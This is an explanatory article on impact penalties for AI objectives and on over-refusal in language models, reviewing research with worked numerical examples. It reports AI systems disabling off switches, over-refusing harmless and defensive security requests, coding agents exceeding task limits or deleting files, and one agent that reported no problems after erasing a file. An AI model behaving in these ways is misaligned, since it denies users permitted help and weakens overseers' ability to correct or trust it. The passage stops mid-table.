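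Suppose the ladybirds in the greenhouse have left 4 aphids, and the system could release 5 parasitic wasps that would kill them and harm nothing else, raising the harvest from 96 to 100. The grower, who still cannot measure the harvest, subtracts 1 point for each aphid left, plus an impact penalty. Releasing the wasps raises the score by 4 points before the impact penalty. A two-way penalty subtracts μ for every plant or insect added or removed, which comes to 9μ for 5 wasps and 4 dead aphids, so the wasps are worth releasing only if μ is below 4/9, or about 0.44. If the penalty didn't count aphids, this threshold would rise to 0.8. A losses-only penalty that covers just bees and plants subtracts nothing, so the system releases the wasps at any μ.

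Suppose the supplier offers 5 beetles instead. They would also eat the last aphids, but then they would fly out through the vents and strip the neighbour's roses, which are on nobody's list.

| Release | Change in score, two-way | Change in score, losses only | Harm outside the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasps | 4 − 9μ | 4 | None |
| Beetles | 4 − 9μ | 4 | The neighbour's roses |

Neither penalty distinguishes the two species. The two-way penalty keeps both out when μ is above 0.44, while the losses-only penalty lets both in at any weight. The better choice depends on how often unfamiliar changes do harm and how bad the harm is. Suppose nine in ten unfamiliar species would each add 4 units to the harvest, and the tenth would do damage worth 50 units. Admitting them all would lose an average of 5 − 3.6 = 1.4 units per species. If the damage were only 20 units, admitting them all would gain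 an average of 1.6 units per species.

A losses-only penalty also needs a definition of loss. If the designer measures the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, removing some counts as a loss. Relative reachability has a similar problem because it averages over every state, including those nobody wants. An agent that permanently turned the gas into rock could no longer reach the states in which that gas was in the air, so it would be penalised for the improvement.

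### Gains in ability and the off switch

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that penalising gains seems odd at first, since nobody minds if a system gets better at the right task. They do so because people must remain able to correct a system that has the wrong task. Suppose people will switch the system off unless it acts, and an auxiliary goal gives 1 point for each step the system is running. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, running forever is worth 10 points and being off is worth 0. The table shows each penalty before scaling, assuming a simulation long enough to include the shutdown.

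| What the system does | Value if it does nothing | Value if it acts | Two-way penalty | Losses-only penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disables the switch before a planned shutdown | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Switches itself off when nobody planned to | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Under the two-way penalty, the system loses points both for preventing a shutdown people planned and for causing one they did not plan. Under the losses-only penalty, it can disable the switch without losing points, which is why those versions failed the off-switch test described earlier.

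Turner gives a broader reason in *Towards a New Impact Measure*. A system that becomes better at achieving many different goals has gained power, whatever its own goal is. A penalty on such gains therefore discourages it from collecting resources or improving itself more than its task requires. Turner expects a system with a good goal to still do good under this penalty, but on a smaller scale. Turner also suspects that relative reachability could strengthen a system's incentive to survive, because a system that is switched off can no longer reach any of the states it could reach before.

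However, the two-way penalty does not distinguish an off switch from any other threat to the system. If a shelf is about to fall on a robot and crush it, stepping aside raises the robot's future abilities as much as disabling a switch would, so the penalty is the same.

Turner's argument is about the system's own power, which many benefits do not increase. For example, releasing wasps gives the greenhouse system no new way to resist the grower. A designer could therefore penalise both gains and losses in the system's abilities, but only losses in its surroundings. Turner and colleagues did not test this combination in their experiments, and it would still allow the beetles.

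### A losses-only penalty with a reward for helping

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) adapts Turner's measure so that it counts only losses. Its tests are based on a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in. An agent in a gridworld earns 1 point for reaching a particular square and loses 0.01 per step. Some squares contain vats, sometimes with a person trapped inside. The agent can smash a vat, but nobody can repair it.

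In one layout, a penalty removed a benefit that the designer had never rewarded. The occupied vat stood on the shortest path, so an agent trained only for the task smashed it to save time and freed the person in 98.7% of episodes. With the losses-only penalty added, the rescue rate fell to 0.3%, because breaking the vat counted as a loss and freeing the person earned nothing to offset it.

Tong and colleagues therefore added a separate reward for improving the other person's prospects. The agent estimates these by imagining itself in that person's position, using what it learned about vats from getting trapped in them. With both terms, agents rescued the person at least 99.5% of the time in each of the four layouts that contained a person. In a simple layout with an empty vat in the way, they left 99.2% of vats intact, while agents trained only for the task left 3.8% intact.

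The rescues depended on a benefit the designers had chosen in advance, an improvement in a person's options. The method might miss benefits that work in some other way. Tong and colleagues also did not test whether their agents would disable an off switch, so their results do not answer Turner's argument for penalising gains.

### Valuing gains and losses separately

A designer can go further and give credit for gains in general. Lindner and colleagues note that the value functions in the formula can reflect how good or bad each kind of side effect is. For example, a designer who values clean air could subtract μ points for each tonne of carbon dioxide the plant releases and add μ/2 for each tonne it removes. But this works only if the designer has thought of clean air. Lindner and colleagues consider how to choose these values an open problem, since a designer can get them wrong in the same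 ways as the original reward.

Victoria Krakovna, who led the work on relative reachability, told the podcast AXRP in 2021 that a useful impact measure probably has to take human values into account. She gave an example she attributed to the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, in which a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. This matters only if the water was special, and the robot can't tell whether it was without knowing what people want. Krakovna suggested giving more weight to the future options that people care about most. This might be no easier than teaching a system human values in general, but a separate term for impact could make the reward easier for people to understand.

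Another option is to put the benefit into the baseline. *Low impact versus low side effects* (Armstrong, 2017) discusses a system for curing cancer whose baseline is a world with no cancer and no terrible side effects. A system can always match a do-nothing baseline by doing nothing, but it may be unable to match this one exactly. It then has to choose among ways of falling short. The easiest might be to take control of everyone's brains and use people to keep every other measurement on target, leaving some metal in their heads as the difference from the baseline.

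Armstrong also shows that the right weights depend on what the penalty is for. If the system's work made Venus 1 degree warmer, people would gladly accept that in return for a cure, so a penalty meant to prevent harm should give the warming little weight. But a penalty meant to contain a powerful system should weight it heavily, because only an immensely powerful system could heat a planet.

### Rewarding the system for keeping future tasks possible

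Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 method rewards the system for how quickly it could complete possible future tasks. In its basic form, the bonus for a task that would take *n* steps is γⁿ, where γ is a discount factor below 1. The bonus grows if the system's side effects make future tasks easier, so this form rewards unforeseen benefits as well as penalising harm.

The basic bonus also gives the system a reason to interfere. In the sushi room, agents that calculated this bonus exactly took the dish away in every episode, because some possible future tasks involved sushi. Krakovna and colleagues corrected this by adding an imaginary copy of the agent that starts the future task from the state inaction would have led to. The agent collects the bonus only when both have finished the task. If the agent takes *n* steps and the copy takes *n*′, the bonus is therefore the smaller of γⁿ and γⁿ′.

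Suppose γ is 0.9 and a future task would take 5 steps by default.

| The agent's effect on the future task | Steps needed | Basic bonus | Bonus with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes it easier | 2 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| None | 5 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Makes it harder | 10 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

With the baseline, exact versions of the agent never took the sushi. Versions that estimated the values with a neural network interfered 0.05 times per episode on average, down from 0.64. But the agent no longer gets any reward for making a future task easier. It may still do so if this doesn't reduce its reward, but it has no reason to take even one extra step. An agent running the chemical plant could remove carbon dioxide without losing points, but would have no incentive to look for a way.

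The baseline can also make the benefits of the task hard to separate from side effects. After a system finds a cure for cancer, for example, people live longer and do things they could not have done otherwise. Krakovna mentioned restarting the baseline once the task is complete, so that these benefits become part of what counts as normal, but called this "a bit hacky".

### Permitting a large effect in advance

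Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, start from the idea that people can describe the good they want from a system more easily than all the harm it might do. They measure impact by comparing the world in which the system is on with one in which nobody ever managed to switch it on. A strict version of this comparison would let the system do almost nothing useful, because even news of its actions might affect politics or the economy. They therefore propose exceptions for effects that people want.

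The simplest exception covers the system's output. If the system produces a message, the designers compare the actual world with one in which a random process produced the same message. The system then gains nothing by changing the world in other ways, but the penalty does not limit the message, which could be dangerous.

A safer version makes the exception depend on success. Suppose the system recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random process picks one if the system is off. The owners announce a success if the chosen stock beats all the others. The penalty compares the world with the system on to the world with it off, assuming that success is announced in both. To avoid the penalty, a successful recommendation has to leave the world much as a lucky random pick would have. The random process succeeds only once in a thousand tries, but a good system might succeed almost every time.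 The system can therefore make a good result far more likely, but only if that result had a reasonable chance of happening without it.

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest dividing the work when the desired result would not happen by chance. In their example, two systems aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. One calculates the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical. Each system's penalty is calculated as if the other were off. The laser would then miss anyway, so supplying the correct coordinate would have little impact. Both systems therefore supply it, and the laser hits the asteroid. The arrangement fails if the systems can observe each other, because each would then have to act as if the other were off while seeing that it was on.

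Armstrong and Levinstein argue for these designs without testing them. All three designs also require someone to choose the benefit beforehand, so they would let a system deflect a known asteroid but would not let a chemical plant remove carbon dioxide if nobody had thought to ask for it.

### Asking about large changes

If the system reports an unforeseen benefit before acting, a person can judge it. Lindner and colleagues suggest that the system ask its designer for feedback when the impact penalty is high, particularly when the penalty conflicts with the task reward. This method needs only a measure of deviation, whereas the regret-based queries described earlier choose questions from a list of known features.

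Suppose the greenhouse system must ask before carrying out any plan with a deviation above 45, where deviation is the number of plants and insects added or removed. Releasing ladybirds has a deviation of 42, so the system can go ahead. Spraying has a deviation of 48, and releasing ladybirds and then wasps has a deviation of 51 (40 dead aphids, 6 ladybirds and 5 wasps), so the system must ask about both. The grower can refuse the spray and approve the wasps. Using beetles instead of wasps also has a deviation of 51, so the system must ask about that too, and a grower who recognises the species can refuse. This is the only arrangement so far that can allow the wasps while blocking the beetles.

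Asking the grower works because the grower knows things that the penalty leaves out. A grower who had never heard of either insect would do no better than the formula. The threshold also misses small changes with serious consequences. For example, releasing one queen ant of an invasive species has a deviation of only 1. A threshold low enough to catch that would make the system ask about almost everything.

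Some benefits also arise through chains of events that a person could not follow. In one of Krakovna's examples, a system serves a man apricots for breakfast instead of the biscuits he wanted, because this will affect how he votes. Krakovna would probably prefer systems not to act this way even when the result is good, because people could not understand what the system was doing or why. On that view, a system should give up some unforeseen benefits to remain understandable.

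### Learning caution first and relaxing it later

Armstrong's later post *AI, learn to be conservative, then learn to be less so* (2021) traces the difficulty to the use of distance formulas, which Armstrong calls "syntactic" because they keep a system near a baseline regardless of what the changes mean to anyone. Preventing side effects properly requires a "semantic" judgement about which changes are desirable and how much each one matters. The sushi and vase examples contain such judgements. It is good for people to eat the sushi they ordered and bad for a vase to break for no reason, and a system that knew this would need no special baseline to behave well in either room.

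The post proposes that a system could learn some of this from what usually happens. Researchers would build many simulated worlds like the sushi and vase rooms, where simulated people already manage acceptably without the system. The system would carry out tasks there while learning which features normally occur together, such as, perhaps, that people usually eat the food they order and seldom put precious vases on unsafe conveyor belts.

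Armstrong expects the result to be far too cautious. A robot surgeon trained this way might hurt its patients to keep their pain after an operation at the usual level. The second stage would therefore reduce the caution while keeping as much of the protection as possible. The post reports no test of this plan. One commenter pointed out that researchers could already combine a stated goal with a reward inferred from people's behaviour, as *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* had done.

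Typical outcomes are a poor guide to unprecedented benefits. A system that had only seen chemical plants release carbon dioxide would learn to treat removing it as abnormal. The second stage would have to teach it that this abnormal result is good, and the post does not explain how.

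## Penalising harmful output in language models

Developers of language models face the same choices as the grower, but they penalise text, so a person or another model has to read each answer and judge whether it is harmful. A model can always avoid the penalty by refusing to answer, because a refusal gives no harmful help. Researchers call it over-refusal when a model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

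### Why refusal is the cheapest safe answer

Suppose the grower asks a chatbot how to get rid of aphids. Its developer trained it with a 1-point penalty for any answer that helps someone kill bees, and no other reward. Recommending the insecticide loses 1 point, while recommending ladybirds or refusing to answer loses none. But if the judge mistakenly penalises 1 in 20 answers about ladybirds because they discuss killing insects, ladybird advice scores −0.05 on average and refusal scores 0. Training then favours refusal, which is the inaction trap in a chatbot. A grower who gets no advice and does nothing harvests 60 units instead of 96, and the penalty does not include this loss.

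*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) gives another reason why models learn to refuse. Unlike a maths problem, which usually has one correct answer, a dangerous request has many harmless responses, all of which earn a high safety score. One stock refusal works for every such request, so a model may learn it more easily than a response suited to each case. Training on stock refusals might also weaken the model's ability to reason, because producing them requires no reasoning about the request.

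A helpfulness reward of more than 0.05 points would fix the grower's chatbot if the reward applied to this question. But developers often train on one set of examples that pairs harmful requests with refusals and another that pairs ordinary requests with helpful answers. A question about killing aphids may appear in neither set, in which case the model's response depends on which set the question resembles more.

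In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), Lu, Xu and colleagues trained three small models on 20,000 ordinary requests with helpful answers and 1,000 harmful requests with refusals. The two larger models learned to refuse over 90% of harmful test requests. All three also refused more than 20% of harmless requests that looked harmful, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. Both kinds of refusal rose together during training. In the smallest model, the probability of refusing even to describe how a hurricane forms reached about 10% for a time, although only 1 in 21 training examples was a refusal.

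### How harmless wording becomes a trigger

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces over-refusal to the harmless parts of harmful requests. In one example, someone asks for help with a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as real customers. Asking for help, making a video and endorsing a product are all harmless, but the training example pairs the whole request with a refusal and doesn't show which part was the problem. The model can therefore learn to refuse the harmless parts too, which Xue and colleagues call "refusal triggers".

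To test this, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite harmful training requests to keep only the harmless content. For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one for steps to open the cabinet legally and securely. They kept only the rewritten requests that GPT-4o would answer, then made three further versions, progressively less like the original. They tried all of these on a version of Meta's Llama 3 that someone had modified so that it rarely refused. The table shows the percentage it refused before and after safety training.

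| Version of the harmless request | Before training | Trained on refusals only | Trained on refusals and helpful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content removed | 3.6 | 100 | 71.4 |
| Same content, reworded | 3.2 | 100 | 70.6 |
| One detail dropped | 3.2 | 99.6 | 64.3 |
| Least like the original | 2.0 | 96.4 | 45.4 |

The last column is the better evidence, since a model trained only on refusals may refuse almost anything. When the training data also included helpful answers, the model refused less often as requests became less like the harmful ones, as we would expect if it had learned to refuse in response to the harmless content of those harmful requests. In a similar test on an older model, Llama 2, the harmless requests it refused were also closer to the triggers in its internal representations than the ones it answered.

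Xue and colleagues' remedy is to train the model on the triggers, paired with helpful answers. They used 248 of these examples and compared them with about 22,000 general ones from a standard collection. The table gives percentages for the same version of Llama 3.

| Test | Before safety training | With 22,000 general examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems refused | 0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
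| Database questions refused | 0.8 | 99.1 | 5.4 |
| General requests refused | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
| Hard harmless requests refused | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| Harmful requests not refused | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |

The hard harmless requests come from OR-Bench, a benchmark of safe requests that look unsafe. The matched examples did far better than the general examples on every harmless test, but the general examples were a weak baseline, since few developers would release a model that refuses 96% of school maths problems. With the matched examples, the model still refused more than half of the hard harmless requests, and it let through more harmful requests than with the general examples. When the researchers used examples that were less like the harmful requests, refusals of general requests rose from 21% to 55%, while the share of harmful requests that got through fell from 8% to 3.5%. They detected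 refusals by looking for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so a useless reply without such a phrase counted as an answer.

### Why correct examples do not prevent false refusals

The matched examples gave the model the right response to risky-looking requests, yet it still refused many of these requests. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, looked for the cause in how training changes a model. Each example produces a gradient, a list of adjustments to the model's internal numbers that would change its response fastest. Refusals of harmful requests use similar words, so their gradients are similar and add up to a strong push in a few directions, while the gradients from helpful answers are more scattered because the answers vary.

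For a harmless request, Chen and colleagues define the model's preference for refusing as

*m* = log *P*(refusal) − log *P*(helpful answer)

A small training step on harmful examples changes this preference by about

η × (overlap with refusing − overlap with helping)

where η is the step size. Each overlap measures how closely the combined gradient of the harmful examples matches the gradient that would make that response to the harmless request more likely. For example, suppose the overlap is 0.6 with refusing and 0.2 with helping, and the step size is 0.1. The step raises the log-probability of refusing by 0.06 and that of helping by 0.02, so *m* rises by 0.04. A correctly labelled harmless example pushes the other way, but it has to overcome this repeated push towards refusal.

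In Llama-2-7B, the researchers found that harmful examples did overlap more with refusing than with helping. They also plotted how the model represented harmful and risky-looking requests at each of its 32 layers. The two kinds were visibly separate at layer 13 but overlapped more and more in later layers, so the model may lose a distinction it made earlier.

The GOAL method changes training in two ways. For harmless examples that look risky, it removes the part of the gradient that lies along the ten main directions of the harmful examples. It also adds a contrastive loss, which trains the model to represent harmful and harmless requests differently. GOAL does not change the harmful examples' own gradients, which push the model towards refusal, because weakening them might make the model answer harmful requests.

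Lu and colleagues also use a contrastive loss, but they apply it in a separate stage before safety training. Chen and colleagues compared both methods with ordinary training on the same kinds of examples. GOAL's training set had 200 harmful requests, 200 ordinary ones and 100 harmless ones that looked risky. The table shows the percentage of OR-Bench's hard harmless requests that each model answered.

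| Model | Before | Ordinary training | Lu and colleagues' method | GOAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 62.3 | 58.1 | 63.0 | 70.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 26.5 | 66.0 | 73.0 | 77.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 20.0 | 59.0 | 61.9 | 73.0 |

Correct examples alone greatly helped both Llama models but made Gemma slightly worse on this test. Of the methods in the table, GOAL did best on all three models, though a fourth method outside the table narrowly beat it on Gemma. Even with GOAL, the models refused 23% to 30% of the hard harmless requests. On a separate set of harmful requests, models trained with GOAL scored 96% or 97% for safety, at least as high as before. All three models are small and date from 2023 or 2024, so the size of the benefit for current models is uncertain.

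### Refusing more without being safer

Over-refusal might be justified if refusals always made models safer. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested whether they do, using 21 models with publicly available weights. The models produced 7.1 million responses to prompts from four benchmarks, and two of the models also classified each response as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. The table shows five of the models on OR-Bench.

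| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |

Airavata refused two in five harmless requests and still gave unsafe answers to more than a tenth of the harmful ones. Qwen did well on both measures. Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.032, so how often a model refused harmless requests barely predicted how often it answered harmful ones unsafely. With so few models, the true correlation could still be moderate in either direction.

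This result need not conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that both kinds of refusal rise together, because they followed individual models through training, while Al Hasan and Biswas compared finished models from different developers. More safety training of the same kind can make one model refuse more of everything, while another developer's better examples produce a model that is both safer and more helpful. Within the Llama and Qwen families, both rates changed little between generations, which Al Hasan and Biswas attribute mainly to how each developer trains its models for safety.

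Error rates also differed between groups. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a message about being proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a reply might seem discriminatory. Airavata gave unsafe answers to 9% of hostile prompts about people with mental disabilities, the highest rate for any group and model. The two judges agreed closely about refusals but much less about which answers were unsafe, so the figures for unsafe answers are less certain.

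### Refusing people who defend computers

Over-refusal can do serious damage in computer security, because defenders have to discuss the same attacks as attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 real, legitimate requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which teams of American students protect live computer systems from professional attackers. Three models from 2024 handled the requests, and the researchers counted a response as a refusal if the model declined, deflected the question or gave only vague guidance.

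The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%. The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of neutral requests that the researchers describe as equivalent in meaning.

These rates imply that only about 120 of the requests contained such words and that fewer than 40 of those were among the 291 refused, so most refusals had some other cause. Campbell and colleagues trained simple programs to predict which requests the models would refuse. A program that used a numerical summary of each request's meaning scored 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while one that used only the presence of attack words and claims of permission scored 0.57. The models seem to have refused requests close in meaning to harmful ones, whether or not they contained a suspicious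 word, much as Xue and colleagues found with refusal triggers.

Language models refused 21.8% of requests in which defenders said they were on the defending team or had permission, compared with 11.6% of requests in which they did not. Removing these statements from the requests that included them cut the refusal rate to 13.7%, which suggests that the statements themselves caused many of the refusals. The models refused 50% of requests that contained both an attack word and a claim of permission.

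Distrust of such claims is partly justified, because attackers make them too. But even a false explanation should only be ignored, leaving the request to be treated as no more dangerous than the same request without one. The competition data contain no requests from real attackers, so they cannot show how many harmful answers the refusals prevented.

The models refused most often where the work most resembled an attack or involved changing a system's defences.

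| Task | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malicious software | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an attack | 18.9% |
| Reading activity logs | 0% |

When a model refuses a request, a person can reword it or do the job by hand. Campbell and colleagues warn that an automated defender may be unable to do either, and could report that it had finished while leaving a system exposed. Attackers can avoid refusals by using models without safety training.

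### Judging the answer instead of the request

A model trained to refuse has to guess what the user intends, and a slight change of wording can change the guess. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe two requests to OpenAI's o3 for the same technical details about igniting a firework compound from a distance. The model fully answered the one worded like an engineering problem and refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

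Their alternative, safe-completion training, rewards the model according to what its answer contains. One automated judge scores helpfulness, *h*, and another scores safety, *s*, each from 0 to 1. A severe violation of the safety policy has a safety score of 0, and a mild one falls somewhere in between. The two scores are then multiplied:

reward = *h* × *s*

Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as explaining a refusal and suggesting a safe alternative. Four answers to the firework question might compare as follows (the scores are invented).

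| Answer | *h* | *s* | Reward for safety alone | Reward *h* × *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical details | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| General explanation | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Refusal with safe alternatives | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Refusal and nothing else | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A reward for safety alone scores a bare refusal at least as high as the general explanation. Multiplying the safety score by helpfulness ranks the general explanation first and the bare refusal last. It also makes the reward less sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly gives 1 in 20 ladybird answers a safety score of 0, perfectly helpful ladybird advice still averages 0.95, while a bare refusal scores 0.

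Multiplying the scores can still favour a response that breaks the rules, however. A fully helpful answer with a mild violation, scored at 0.8 for safety, would earn 0.8 and beat the general explanation. The designer still has to decide how much safety to trade for help, but does so by setting the scale for mild violations instead of a penalty weight. The right response also still depends on the request. Under the policy, the model should refuse to give even general information if a user says they want to blow up a building.

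Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one with refusal training and one with safe-completion training, and tested them on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. Safe-completion training made answers safer when the user's intent was unclear. Safety was otherwise similar, apart from a small decline on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. The researchers also asked reviewers to compare the two models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without showing them OpenAI's policy. Reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's 30%, with the rest tied.

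The gain in helpfulness was largest for malicious requests, at more than 1 point on a scale from 1 to 4. A bare refusal scores 1 and a response that offers safety information scores 2, so much of the gain may come from more informative refusals. The gain was small on clearly harmless requests, where any refusal is a mistake. The matched comparison is therefore stronger evidence that safe-completion training helps models handle ambiguous requests than that it reduces over-refusal.

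OpenAI used the method in GPT-5. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, including some harmless ones, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 also differed from o3 in its design, data and general ability, so the method may explain only part of the improvement.

### Rewarding risky thoughts and safe answers

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, so developers can reward the reasoning as well as the answer. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, argue that this reasoning often only confirms a decision the model has already made. They gave four existing models 1,000 harmful prompts and found that the models seldom explored a harmful interpretation. When they did, their final answers tended to be more harmful.

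Kim and Kumar therefore reward a model for thinking through the harmful possibility and then giving a safe answer. On harmful prompts, the reward for the reasoning is its harmfulness score, capped at 0.3, and the reward for the answer is 1 minus its harmfulness score. For example, reasoning scored at 0.5 and an answer scored at 0.1 would receive 0.3 and 0.9. On harmless prompts, they reward helpfulness to stop the model from refusing everything. They hope that working out what a harmful answer would involve helps the model recognise when a request does not call for one.

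Training was unstable when the reasoning reward and the safety reward were added together. Safe answers were easy to learn, so the safety reward soon stopped improving while the reasoning became more and more harmful. The harmful reasoning then spread to harmless prompts and made those answers less helpful. Training was stable only when the reasoning reward applied to the reasoning text and the safety reward applied to the answer.

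The resulting model, SEAR-1.5B, scored 0.930 on a measure that combines resistance to attacks with willingness to answer harmless requests that look harmful. A version trained only on the safety of its answers scored 0.892, and one that received the combined reward scored 0.910. The measure is the quadratic mean of the two rates:

score = √((safety² + compliance²)/2)

This formula only lightly penalises a model for doing well on one measure and badly on the other. A model that refused everything would have perfect safety and no compliance, yet would score √(1/2), or about 0.71. A rise from 0.892 to 0.930 could therefore come from better safety, fewer false refusals or both.

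SEAR also gave safer answers when an attacker wrote the start of its reasoning. On one set of harmful prompts, they averaged 0.901 for safety, compared with 0.869 for the version trained only on its answers. But the method is hard to recommend where users can read the reasoning, which may contain harmful details. The opposite approach, penalising visible signs of misconduct, can teach a model to conceal them.

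### Removing a subject from the training data

A developer can also try to prevent harmful answers by leaving the relevant knowledge out of the training data. This appeals most to developers who publish their models' weights, because anyone who downloads the weights can train the model to stop refusing. Xue and colleagues' version of Llama 3 was a model of this kind.

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed material related to cyberattacks and computer security from its training text and reinforcement learning tasks, but kept general coding skills. Moonshot said it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model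 scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

Despite the 9.5-point drop, the filtered model kept about nine tenths of the original score and still did better than its predecessor. But it failed 19% of the test, twice the original model's 9.5%. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* advertises major advances in coding, and general coding skill may account for much of the remaining hacking ability.

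The score does not measure how much defensive skill the model lost, but some loss seems likely because defenders must find flaws before they can fix them. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the removed material included vulnerability research, which is useful to both attackers and defenders. Moonshot itself argues that open-weight models can improve security by helping organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention, but a model that is worse at finding flaws is less useful for this.

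The filtering may have reduced performance on other defensive tasks by more or less than the hacking test suggests. Suppose the unfiltered version could repair 80% of a set of known flaws. The filtered version might still repair 80% if general coding skill is enough, or only 60% if repairs depend on knowing how attacks work. Either result would be consistent with a hacking score of 81%. To find out, Moonshot would have to test both versions on tasks such as repairing code, analysing malicious software and securing a system, then compare the losses with the 9.5 points lost on the hacking test. If defensive skill fell by at least as much as hacking skill, the filtering would have weakened defenders who rely on the model, while attackers could switch to another.

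Missing knowledge is also harder for users to notice than a refusal. The students in the cyber-defence competition could see when a model had refused, and rewording their requests often helped. A model that has never learned how an attack works may give a confident but incomplete answer, and rewording the question will not supply the missing knowledge.

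## Testing what the objective damaged or lost

A system's own reward cannot reveal losses that the reward leaves out, so the grower needs a test that measures things the objective ignores. A suitable procedure has six steps:

1. Record the state of everything the system can reach, before and after it acts. This reveals damage that the system does not report.
2. Run the same situation with a system that does nothing. This reveals changes wrongly blamed on the system, and damage hidden by other changes.
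3. Report task success, penalised outcomes and other losses separately. This reveals a loss that a gain elsewhere would hide in a single total.
4. Plant useful members of the penalised class and count the survivors. Deaths suggest that the class is too broad or the system's methods too crude.
5. Repeat the test with several penalty weights. This reveals whether a small error in the weight would change what the system does.
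6. Repeat it in settings the designer did not use. This reveals good behaviour that depended on the original conditions.

### Recording changes and counting survivors

The record of damage should come from the environment, because a system's own account may be wrong. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reported no problems right after it had erased a file. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that maintain software infrastructure. For each task, they listed what the agent should change and what it had to leave alone, then compared files, command logs and services before and after. Most of the requests were deliberately vague. The agent crossed at least one boundary in 56% to 68% of the runs in which it acted, depending on the agent and model.

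A record of one system still cannot separate its effects from everything else that happened. Suppose 2 of the 10 bees die in a cold spell, and 2 die in an idle greenhouse next door. With only a before-and-after record, the grower would wrongly attribute both deaths to the system. Comparing only the final counts would also mislead if the idle greenhouse had started with fewer bees, so the grower needs both comparisons. *Widespread Underestimation of Drought Impacts on River Ecosystems* cites simulations in which ecological studies that combined the two always got the direction of an effect right, while studies that used only one got it right 70% of the time.

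Tests of real insecticides make a similar correction when they count survivors. In *Lethal and Sublethal Effects of Selected Insecticides*, 49% of a predatory bug's eggs failed to hatch after treatment with one insecticide, compared with 4% of untreated eggs. The corrected death rate is (49 − 4)/(100 − 4), or about 47%. The study then combines deaths with changes in egg-laying:

total effect = 100 − (100 − corrected death rate) × (egg-laying with treatment ÷ egg-laying without it)

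An insecticide that halved egg-laying without killing anything would therefore score 50%, which counts as slightly harmful. The grower should likewise check whether surviving bees still pollinate.

### Varying the test

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, put the only copy of some working passwords in an old file, in a folder with two junk files and two project files. They asked four agents to tidy the folder, and three deleted the passwords.

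The wording of a test can also reveal the correct behaviour. In a larger set of scenarios, Qu and colleagues removed the passage stating what the agent was allowed to do and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. The share of runs in which Claude Code exceeded its task rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. A test that states the limits measures whether an agent obeys them when told, but users often don't state them.

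Natural conditions can also affect whether a test detects damage. *Insecticide application timing effects on alfalfa insect communities* reports significantly fewer ladybirds in plots sprayed at the standard time than in unsprayed plots in 2021. In 2020 the difference could have been due to chance, so a test run only in that year might have missed the damage.

Testers should also avoid training an agent on the measures they use to test it. *SafeLife 1.0* warns that an agent trained on its side-effect score would learn to protect the green cells in the test without learning to avoid side effects in general.

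### Results for the greenhouse

Suppose the grower tests the objective that subtracts λ points from the harvest for each insect left. The grower's last step is to repeat the test in a dull season, when every harvest is half as large.

| Season | λ | Action | Harvest | Insects left | Bees alive, of 10 | Plants alive, of 100 |
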